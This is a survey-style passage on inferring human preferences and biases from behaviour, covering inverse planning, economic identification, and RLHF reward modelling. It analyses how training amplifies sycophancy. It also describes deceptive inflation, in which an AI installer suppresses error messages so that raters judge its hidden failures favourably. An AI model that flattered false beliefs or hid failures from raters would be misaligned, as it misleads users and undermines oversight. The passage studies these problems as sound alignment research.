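Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, reverse the usual problem by assuming that the rewards are known and inferring the bias. In their model, a driver pays attention to some of the objects on the road and then plans optimally as though the others did not exist. The probability of attending to a set of objects C is

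P(C) ∝ exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C))

where V(C) is the reward that the resulting plan would really earn, |C| is the number of objects in the set, which stands for mental effort, and H(C) is the driver's bias towards noticing some kinds of object. The bias has a weight λ for each kind. A driver from a warm region might have a negative λ for ice.

Suppose noticing an ice patch raises a driver's expected reward from 85 to 90. With no bias, the driver notices it 98% of the time, because 90 − 1 is 4 more than 85. With a bias of λ = −10 for ice, the driver notices it about once in 400 trips. An observer who repeatedly sees the driver cross the ice can therefore infer the bias.

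The observer does not see which objects the driver noticed, so the likelihood of a trip is a sum over every possible set C of noticed objects. Each term is the probability of the driver's actions given C, multiplied by P(C). The best estimate of the weights is the one that makes the recorded trips most likely.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid with ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and gave each driver three weights (λ) between −50 and 50, one for each kind of object. They recovered the weights for ice and cones well from 125 trips per driver, but those for parked cars less accurately. A driver who hit a parked car lost 100 points, and the trip ended. If noticing a car raises the expected reward from −100 to 90, even a driver with λ = −50 for parked cars will notice it, and so will behave exactly like one with λ = 50. Trips where the car is out of the way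 also provide little information about the weight, since noticing the car would not change the route. The method therefore has most trouble estimating biases about the most dangerous objects, because the danger keeps those biases from affecting behaviour.

Researchers also tested whether inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) could explain a driver's failure to notice ice as a liking for it. They gave the IRL observer the true rewards and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice between cones, along with the discount factor and two kinds of noise. The fitted model was more erratic than the driver and sometimes missed the goal. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted model mostly used the first. This particular bonus was therefore a poor substitute for inattention. An observer free to choose any reward function could have matched how often the driver made each move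 in each position, though the resulting rewards might have little to do with what the driver wanted.

A second test used ten traffic scenes from recordings by Waymo, a self-driving car company. The researchers simulated 215 drivers who each noticed one other vehicle per trip, with biases that depended on that vehicle's position, direction and approach. To avoid computing a new plan for every possible lapse of attention, they hid the unnoticed vehicles from a driving policy that was already trained. Twelve minutes of driving per simulated driver was enough to recover the weights reliably, and more data improved the estimates only a little.

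The surrounding traffic came from real recordings, but the drivers whose biases the method inferred were all simulated. Each simulated driver also kept the same focus throughout a nine-second trip, whereas a real driver would notice a car that suddenly braked. Banerjee and colleagues list testing the method on human behaviour and inferring rewards and biases together as future work. If the rewards were also unknown, a driver who clipped traffic cones could have either overlooked them or not minded hitting them.

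### Separating preferences from beliefs

Economists face a similar ambiguity when they estimate preferences and beliefs together. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust show why behaviour contains too little information to identify both. In a task with ten states and three actions, a policy consists of 20 free probabilities, two for each state. An observer who knew nothing else would have to use those 20 numbers to infer 30 rewards, 270 believed transition probabilities and a discount factor.

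The lunch example has the same problem on a smaller scale. With β = 1, the office worker crosses the park on 69% of days. Suppose the observer knows everything except the reward for a table meal and the worker's belief about the chance of getting a table. The 69% rate implies that a table meal is worth 6 if the worker thinks the chance is 75%, or 8 if the worker thinks it is 50%, and both explanations predict exactly the same choices.

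One solution is to study people whose rewards are known. Rawat and Rust describe research by Axel Anderson, Rust and others on professional tennis servers, who presumably want to win the game. The researchers set the reward to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and placed some restrictions on the form of the beliefs. They could then infer from the direction of each serve how the server thought it affected the chance of winning. They concluded that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs are distorted. In the lunch example, an observer who knew that a table meal was worth 6 could likewise infer a belief of 75%.

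Most economic studies take the opposite approach and assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The observer then finds that the café has a free table on three days out of four and infers a reward of 6. If the worker has been unlucky and believes the chance is only 50%, the true reward is 8, so the estimate is too low.

Some recent IRL methods learn directly from recorded sequences of states and actions, without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that these "model-free" methods still assume rational expectations, because they treat what happened next as what the person expected to happen.

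Even when people's beliefs are correct and their discount factor is known, their choices do not determine their rewards. Economists often also assume that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Rawat and Rust give the example of a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) on people reading serialised fiction online. The anchor action is giving up a story, which has a reward of 0 and ends the reader's choices about that story. This lets the researchers separate enjoyment of the present chapter from hope for later ones.

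A wrong anchor produces wrong rewards without making the fit worse. Suppose the canteen meal is worth 3 to the office worker, but the observer fixes it at 2. The observer then infers that a table meal is worth 4.67 instead of 6, and the model still predicts that the worker crosses the park on 69% of days. The error affects predictions only when the situation changes. If the café had a free table half the time, the worker would cross on 48% of days, but the observer would predict 55%.

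Observing people in several environments can also help. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the rewards up to a constant. They also cite a later result that experts with different planning horizons can reveal both rewards and discount factors. The first result covers people with false beliefs only if the observer knows what they expect in each environment.

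An experimenter can sometimes arrange to know what a person believes. Suppose the café reserves a table for the office worker on certain days and tells the worker in advance. On those days, a worker who values the table meal at 6 crosses the park 85% of the time, and one who values it at 8 crosses 97% of the time, so the observer can estimate the reward from how often the worker crosses. The observer can then use the worker's choices on ordinary days to infer the worker's belief about finding a table. This works only if the worker trusts the promise and enjoys a reserved table as much as any other.

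A fitted model can be partly tested by its predictions in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust report cases in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. They also note that some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data, so an economist can sometimes answer a policy question without identifying the rewards.

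These methods mostly assume that people make the best choice given their beliefs. Rawat and Rust say there is relatively little work on people who cannot optimise, or on whether poor choices come from limited ability or false beliefs. For example, a tennis player who is wrong about the odds of winning with a wide serve and one who knows the odds but cannot work out the best strategy may both serve wide too often. Better information would help only the first player.

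### Predicting choices from large datasets

Researchers with enough data can also predict choices without first deciding what causes errors. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices in almost 10,000 problems, each offering two gambles. They trained neural networks on these choices, some free to learn any pattern and others restricted to the form of a psychological theory. Existing theories predicted the choices less accurately than one in which the way people weigh payoffs and probabilities depends on the gambles they are comparing.

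Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to many kinds of experiment in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They created Centaur by training a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised cognitive models did.

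Critics object that good predictions do not show that Centaur reaches its answers as people do. Some have reported that it still predicts well when they remove a task's instructions or replace them with misleading ones, which suggests that it relies partly on patterns in earlier choices. People often repeat or alternate their responses, so a model can predict many of those responses without representing what people are trying to achieve. The objection matters more for working out what someone wants than for predicting their next response in a familiar experiment.

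Language models without such training may have a different fault. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, asked models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to predict people's choices between gambles. The models predicted that people would choose the option with the higher average payoff more often than they actually did. When the models inferred preferences from people's decisions, their inferences correlated strongly with those of human observers. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, so this agreement does not show that the inferences were right. These findings may not hold for later models.

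### Why a perfect predictor cannot identify mistakes

A model that predicted every choice would amount to Christiano's complete table of behaviour, which does not identify any choice as a mistake. For example, a person may take a certain 4 over a coin toss for 10 or nothing. The toss pays 5 on average, so the choice is a mistake if the person cares only about the average, but a good one if they dislike uncertainty. A prediction that 70% of people will take the 4 is equally accurate in either case.

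Rawat and Rust give a formula for a reward function that always fits behaviour perfectly but need not describe what anyone wants. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it:

R(s, a) = ln P(a | s)

Under maximum causal entropy with β = 1, the office worker crosses the park on 72% of days, so the formula gives crossing a reward of ln 0.72 = −0.33 and the canteen ln 0.28 = −1.27. With these rewards, every state has a value of 0, so nothing that happens later affects the choice, and the model reproduces the 72%. But if the café never had a free table, the formula's rewards would still predict 72%, while the worker's actual rewards imply about 20%.

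A test in new circumstances would expose that reward function, but it would not expose every false one. Shah and colleagues also measured how well each method predicted actions after they moved the walls of the grid and left the rewards in place. The results for the simulated person who planned optimally were:

| Planner used to infer the rewards | Actions predicted correctly | Score of the inferred rewards |
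|---|---|---|
| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 25.7% | 98.1 |
| Network trained by Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9 |
| Network trained by Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5 |
| Network trained together with the rewards from a random start | 72.4% | 2.6 |

The method that predicted actions best learned almost nothing about the rewards. It scored 2.6 for all twelve simulated people, so apparently the inferred rewards did not depend on whom it observed and the network's weights accounted for the behaviour. The exact planner predicted actions worst, although its assumption about this person was correct. Shah and colleagues note that several actions are often equally good, which makes it hard to predict which one a person takes. A network can predict better by learning how a person breaks ties, but those choices are not evidence of which outcomes the person prefers.

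An accurate predictor can still supply facts that an observer needs. Suppose it predicts that 70% of people will take the certain 4 at first, but only 40% will after watching a hundred tosses. An observer who thinks experience corrects mistakes would conclude that many people were too cautious at first. Another might think the repeated tosses made people forget how unpleasant it is to lose a single one, and would trust their first choices instead. The two percentages don't show which observer is right.

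## Human comparisons in the training of language models

Language model developers also infer a reward function from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that accounts for these choices. Fitting the reward model requires a decision model. Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

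### From marks to rewards

The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. For a prompt x, it gives the probability that a rater prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ as

P(y₁ over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

This is Boltzmann rationality for two options, with β set to 1.

Developers fit the reward model by minimising

loss = −Σ ln P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

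where the sum runs over all the comparisons. If the reward model puts the chosen answer 1 ahead, that comparison adds 0.31 to the loss, and if it puts the chosen answer 1 behind, 1.31. Minimising this loss is the same as finding the rewards that make the raters' choices most likely. A pair may get only one rating, so the network has to pool evidence from similar answers to other prompts.

Suppose a user states a false belief and asks about it, and raters compare an answer that flatters the user by agreeing with one that corrects the mistake. If raters prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time, its fitted reward is higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The 95% margin of error on this gap is about 0.40 after 100 comparisons, so the two rewards could still be nearly equal, but it falls to 0.04 after 10,000. The extra labels only increase confidence that the false answer is better, because the Bradley-Terry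 model can treat only the 40% of choices that favour the correction as random errors.

The last stage of training enlarges the error. The developers look for the policy π that maximises

average reward − τ × KL divergence of π from the original model

where τ is the penalty weight. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, give the solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / τ)

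Here π₀ is the original model. This is the formula for a person with a limited budget for deliberation, with π₀ replacing habit. With τ = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of the false answer by exp(0.405 / 0.1), or 1.5 to the tenth power, which is about 58.

| Original model gives the false answer | After training with τ = 1 | After training with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 1.5% | 37% |
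| 10% | 14% | 87% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |

A language model that started with even odds of giving either response and had a penalty weight of 1 would give the preferred response 60% of the time, matching the raters. With weaker penalties, the trained model would give that response almost every time, even though only a slight majority of raters preferred it.

### When training amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this training increases it. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user's false belief. Training changes that share by

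p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r / τ) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is its average over the correcting ones and Z is its average over all of them. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. If the penalty is strong enough for training to change the model only a little, a simpler condition is sufficient, that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

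Shapira and colleagues trace this second condition to the raters. For every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer, they convert the raters' preference for the agreeing answer to log-odds, then average the results over all pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters, the average reward is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones exactly when this average is positive. If the model fits them only roughly, the average has to be large enough to outweigh the error of the fit.

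Very light training can make a model less sycophantic even when raters prefer agreement in most pairs. For example, a model might have one answer that corrects the user and ten equally common answers that agree. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so crude that they prefer it only 1% of the time. The average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09, so very light training slightly reduces sycophancy. With stronger training (τ = 0.1), however, m₁ is about 52 times m₀, and agreement rises steeply because the model drops the crude answer and keeps the nine that raters like. A negative average can therefore give false reassurance about a model that developers go on to train hard.

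Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer, to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake had the higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and decreased it on the others.

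The second test supports the mechanism, but its result was expected, since picking high-scoring answers should favour the kind of answer that scores higher. It also showed that a tilt measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The 30 to 40% figure means that these reward models favoured correction on most prompts. Because the experiment measured reward models, it can't show how much of the tilt came from raters and how much from errors in generalising from their choices. As evidence that raters contribute, Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Sharma and others, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. They conjecture that the effect is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake.

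Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is τ × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the 60% example, this penalty is 0.41, which exactly cancels the fitted gap, so a model that began with 10% false answers ends with 10%. They prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training. They did not test the penalty, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

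The correction requires a detector of agreement, including agreement expressed through tone or selective framing, and training may produce answers that the detector misses. It also requires knowing which of the users' beliefs are false. Anyone who knows this has already judged that the raters who preferred the flattering answer were wrong, and that judgement could not be made from the raters' choices alone.

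### How firmly raters hold their preferences

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater already values each answer before being asked to compare them. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how well raters recognize their own choices, using a method that psychologists had developed with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice on a separate page. In four trials per person, 200 in all, that page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected.

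Participants noticed only 9.0% of the swaps, close to the 13% in the original experiment with faces, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate. The 95% interval for missed swaps, 86.2% to 94.2%, is somewhat too narrow because it treats the 200 trials as independent, although each person contributed four.

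The participants had already made their choices when the swap took place, and an RLHF dataset would have recorded those choices correctly, so the result does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong. Some of the justifications matched the original answer rather than the one on the page. A person who has read 40 unfamiliar texts may not remember which was which. The result is better evidence against relying on raters' explanations than against relying on their labels.

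Wu reports that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of comparisons. If everyone followed the same Bradley-Terry model and the gap between the two answers were the same in every pair, that rate would mean each rater picked the better answer about 67% of the time.

Wu also swapped labels at random before fitting reward models. The average margin between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% wrong labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one, while accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed. The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this. If raters prefer an answer 80% of the time and 30% of the labels then flip at random, the recorded rate is 62% and the implied reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.49, but the same answer still has the higher reward. Errors concentrated in close comparisons did far more damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest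 margins nearly destroyed the signal, whereas reversing the 30% with the largest left it mostly intact.

Language models used in place of human raters have other weaknesses. Wu told fifteen models, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time. Several had apparently been checking the claim against their written reasoning. When Wu had the models first give only their choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. When openly pressed to change a correctly reported choice, the models gave way at a median rate of 91.4%.

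Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't record a preference. They distinguish non-attitudes, where a person answers without having a view, from constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Other responses come from misunderstanding the task, and some do express a settled preference. The distinction comes from decades of survey research, in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers.

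Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, a dataset of judgements about harmful prompts, 36% did. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two descriptions of the same sabotage of a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

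These are ratings on a scale, and a person who uses the scale erratically might still compare two answers consistently. The PluriHarms figures also come from only seven pairs of prompts. The most important finding in practice is that the less consistent annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and that removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this could be because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100, the top of the scale, has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing these annotators would give a better reward model.

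A choice model can treat unstable answers as weak preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, for example, a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation for constructed preferences but not for non-attitudes or for answers that depend on wording. The effect of non-attitudes on the fitted model depends on how people answer when they have no view. Suppose half of all raters choose the true answer 80% of the time and the other half have no opinion. If the second half choose at random, the true answer wins 65% of comparisons, so the fitted gap between the answers is too small but has the right sign. If they always pick the more agreeable answer, and that answer is false, it wins 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 60% of comparisons, and the fitted gap has the wrong sign.

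The same rater may also choose differently on different days. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward, for example by making emotionally validating answers more attractive. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data yet. If two thirds of the labels came from strained raters who chose the true answer 30% of the time, and the rest from rested raters who chose it 60% of the time, the true answer would be chosen only 40% of the time overall. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would not help. Most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from people who screen harmful content, not from people who compare answers.

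### Judging a step by where it leads

Raters may also hold firm preferences about something other than the sum of rewards in what they see. The regret model from the delivery game puts the negative of a path's regret into the formula in place of its total reward, where

regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a))

and V(s) is the value of acting optimally from state s.

The reward and regret models can make different predictions about a single turn of a conversation. Suppose a user's request is ambiguous. A clarifying question has a reward of -1 now but leads to a conversation worth 5, while a guess has a reward of 1 now and leads to one worth 2. Raters who judge only the turn's immediate reward prefer the guess 88% of the time. Raters who judge by regret prefer the question 73% of the time, because the question has no regret and the guess has a regret of 1. The two models make the same prediction if both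 answers start from the same prompt and end the conversation. The difference matters for longer exchanges and for systems that carry out tasks in many steps.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited comparisons by regret always lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies, and that comparisons by summed reward sometimes don't. In one example, a person chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning W or losing 10. Someone who always prefers the higher total ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, whether W is 9 or 11, so their comparisons don't show whether W is above 10, which is when the gamble is worth taking. If W is 11, someone who judges by regret prefers the gamble even when it loses, which reveals that it was the better decision. Random errors would give the summed-reward model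 some of this information too, because their frequency depends on the size of W.

A second ambiguity remains even when the model of human choice includes noise. Adding the same number to the reward of every step leaves every comparison between paths of equal length unchanged, but it can reverse the best policy in a task that may end early. If each step before reaching a goal has a reward of −1, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the best policy becomes avoiding the goal indefinitely.

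That ambiguity also affects a learner who applies the wrong one of the two models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the learner interprets their choices as comparisons of summed reward. The learner then mistakes the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), for reward. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for the others, so in the example it would be 0 for the clarifying question and −1 for the guess. A system that picks the action with the higher number at each turn chooses correctly. But the comparisons fit values of 3 and 2 equally well, and a system that added up those values over a whole conversation would gain by prolonging it.

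Later work has varied what the rater is assumed to add up. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a model based on the change in expected return, which counts the reward along a path plus the improvement in the person's prospects from its start to its end. Unlike the regret model, it gives credit for luck. The bootstrapped return, a related proposal from 2024, doesn't assume that people value those prospects as if everything afterwards would go optimally. Contrastive preference learning, from 2023, keeps the regret model but learns a policy directly, which avoids recomputing optimal values each time the reward estimate changes. The summed-reward model remains popular because it is simpler to fit.

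All versions of the regret model assume that raters can recognise a good decision. This is plausible when they judge a vehicle's moves on a small grid, but less so when they judge a step in a long proof or a software project.

### Judging what the rater can't see

Raters may see only the report of a task and not the work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, keep Boltzmann rationality but apply it to what the rater believes happened:

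P(report 1 over report 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(E₁ − E₂)))

Each E is the average total reward over the courses of events the rater considers possible after reading that report. If the learner assumes raters saw everything, it infers how good each course of events looks instead of how good it is.

Their main example is a system that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, while no attempt is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater thinks it equally likely that the system hid a failure or never tried, and so values that log at −3. With β = 1, the rater chooses it over the log with the visible error 88% of the time, despite disliking hidden errors more than visible ones. The rater would prefer the log with the visible error only if they thought a hidden failure was more than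 five times as likely as no attempt.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy looks better than the truly best one by making raters overestimate it more. The opposite fault is overjustification, in which a policy gives up real reward to keep raters from underestimating it. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that when events fully determine what raters observe, a policy that looks best but is not must show at least one of the two faults.

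A learner that knew exactly what raters believe could use the formula above instead of the standard one. That would remove the misspecification but may not remove all the ambiguity. If a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system would have hidden an error, raters' choices depend only on the average value of the two cases. When the rater thinks them equally likely, a value of 6 for not hiding errors and 4 for hiding them fits the choices as well as the reverse, which would make the learned reward favour hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, where no such ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred rewards.

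Lang and colleagues tested the corrected model on a simulated rater in four small settings. The standard method chose a wrong action in all four. The corrected one chose the best action in three, but the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback there was ambiguous. The learner was also given the rater's beliefs, which it would not have in practice. Real people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. Other options are to inspect some cases fully or to let raters question the system, which helps only if its answers are honest.

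Lang et al. cite two other 2024 studies, Denison et al. and Wen et al., as detailed experimental evidence that training on partial observations or on hurried raters' judgements can produce deceptive behaviour.

### Giving biased comparisons less weight

One repair keeps the Boltzmann formula and gives every comparison its own β. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that a cognitive bias explains the rater's choice, and then set

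β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k is how sharply it falls. Choices that look sound get a β near 1 and suspicious ones a β near 0.

The method depends on β varying with the answer that the rater chose and not only with the question. In the 60% example, a β of 0.2 for every comparison would increase the inferred gap to 0.41 / 0.2 = 2.03 in favour of the false answer, if the reward model fitted the choices exactly. With a β of 0.2 only for choices of the false answer and 1 for choices of the true one, the best fit puts the true answer ahead by about 1.6. This is no longer a decision model in the usual sense, because at that fit the two formulas give a 42% chance of choosing the false answer and an 83% chance of choosing the true one, which add up to more than 100%. The method is better understood as a way of discounting evidence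 that someone has judged unreliable.

In the main test, simulated raters preferred the biased answer in three out of four comparisons. A language model trained with the varying β answered 67.6% of new questions correctly, compared with 42.4% before training and under 2% after training with any fixed β. This failure of the fixed values is expected, because each of them ranks the biased answer higher. On a smaller set of questions, the scores were 49.2% and about 10%. A second language model also improved, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

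The benefit depended on how well the judge detected each bias. Compared with training with a fixed β, the score rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four where it did little better than guessing. Horter and colleagues had also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, and they chose k and θ to separate correct from biased answers. The method therefore assumes that someone knows what unbiased choices look like, which is reasonable for a puzzle about probability but much less so for a question about how blunt a doctor should be. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and argue for correcting only biases that psychologists have established by experiment.

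### Replacing the choice formula

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the decision model but does without a separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi explain that the formula for the best policy can be rearranged to express each answer's reward as τ ln(π / π₀) plus a constant. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the language model directly on the comparisons. If the fit is exact, DPO still multiplies the odds of the false answer in the 60% example by 58.

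Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and others proposed in 2024, replaces the usual decision model with one based on prospect theory. Raters mark single answers as good or bad, which makes feedback easier to collect than comparisons between pairs. The training loss treats good and bad marks asymmetrically to reflect loss aversion. The method therefore assumes that loss aversion, which was found in people's choices between gambles, also describes how they judge text.

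Loss aversion is unrelated to flattery, so modelling it in KTO does not stop training from favouring flattering answers. Suppose raters mark a flattering answer good 60% of the time and a true one good 40% of the time, and each bad mark counts twice as much as a good one. The flattering answer then scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the true one scores 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.8. The extra weight on bad marks lowers both scores, but the true answer still scores below the flattering one.

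Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences form a single order. Raters may prefer answer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone, and no set of rewards can reproduce such a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback drops rewards and searches for a policy whose answers raters prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time.

Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. If they compare each pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first because it wins the most comparisons. A system trained hard to maximize the fitted scores would nearly always give A, although raters usually prefer C to A. The Nash policy gives C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, and raters don't prefer any other policy to it more than half the time. Raheja and Pochhi report an algorithm with a proof that it converges to such a policy,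 but the proof doesn't show that the policy serves people better. If raters usually prefer a flattering answer to a true one, and those are the only two options, the Nash policy flatters every time unless there is a penalty for departing from the original model.

A cycle or an even split can also arise because different raters want different things. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that separate pairwise comparisons can't identify the mixture of tastes. For instance, half the raters might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so that every pair splits evenly. Every pair would also split evenly if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if no rater had a preference. The compromise that nobody ranks last is B in the first case and A in the second. Rankings of all three answers, or several comparisons known to come from the same rater, would show which case holds. Methods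 that model a mixture of raters can use such data to estimate a separate reward for each group.

Mixture models still assume that each group's choices reflect what its members want. Given enough data, a mixture model could separate the raters who choose the true answer 80% of the time from those who always pick the agreeable one. It would then infer that the second group prefers agreeable answers, and a personalised system would flatter them.
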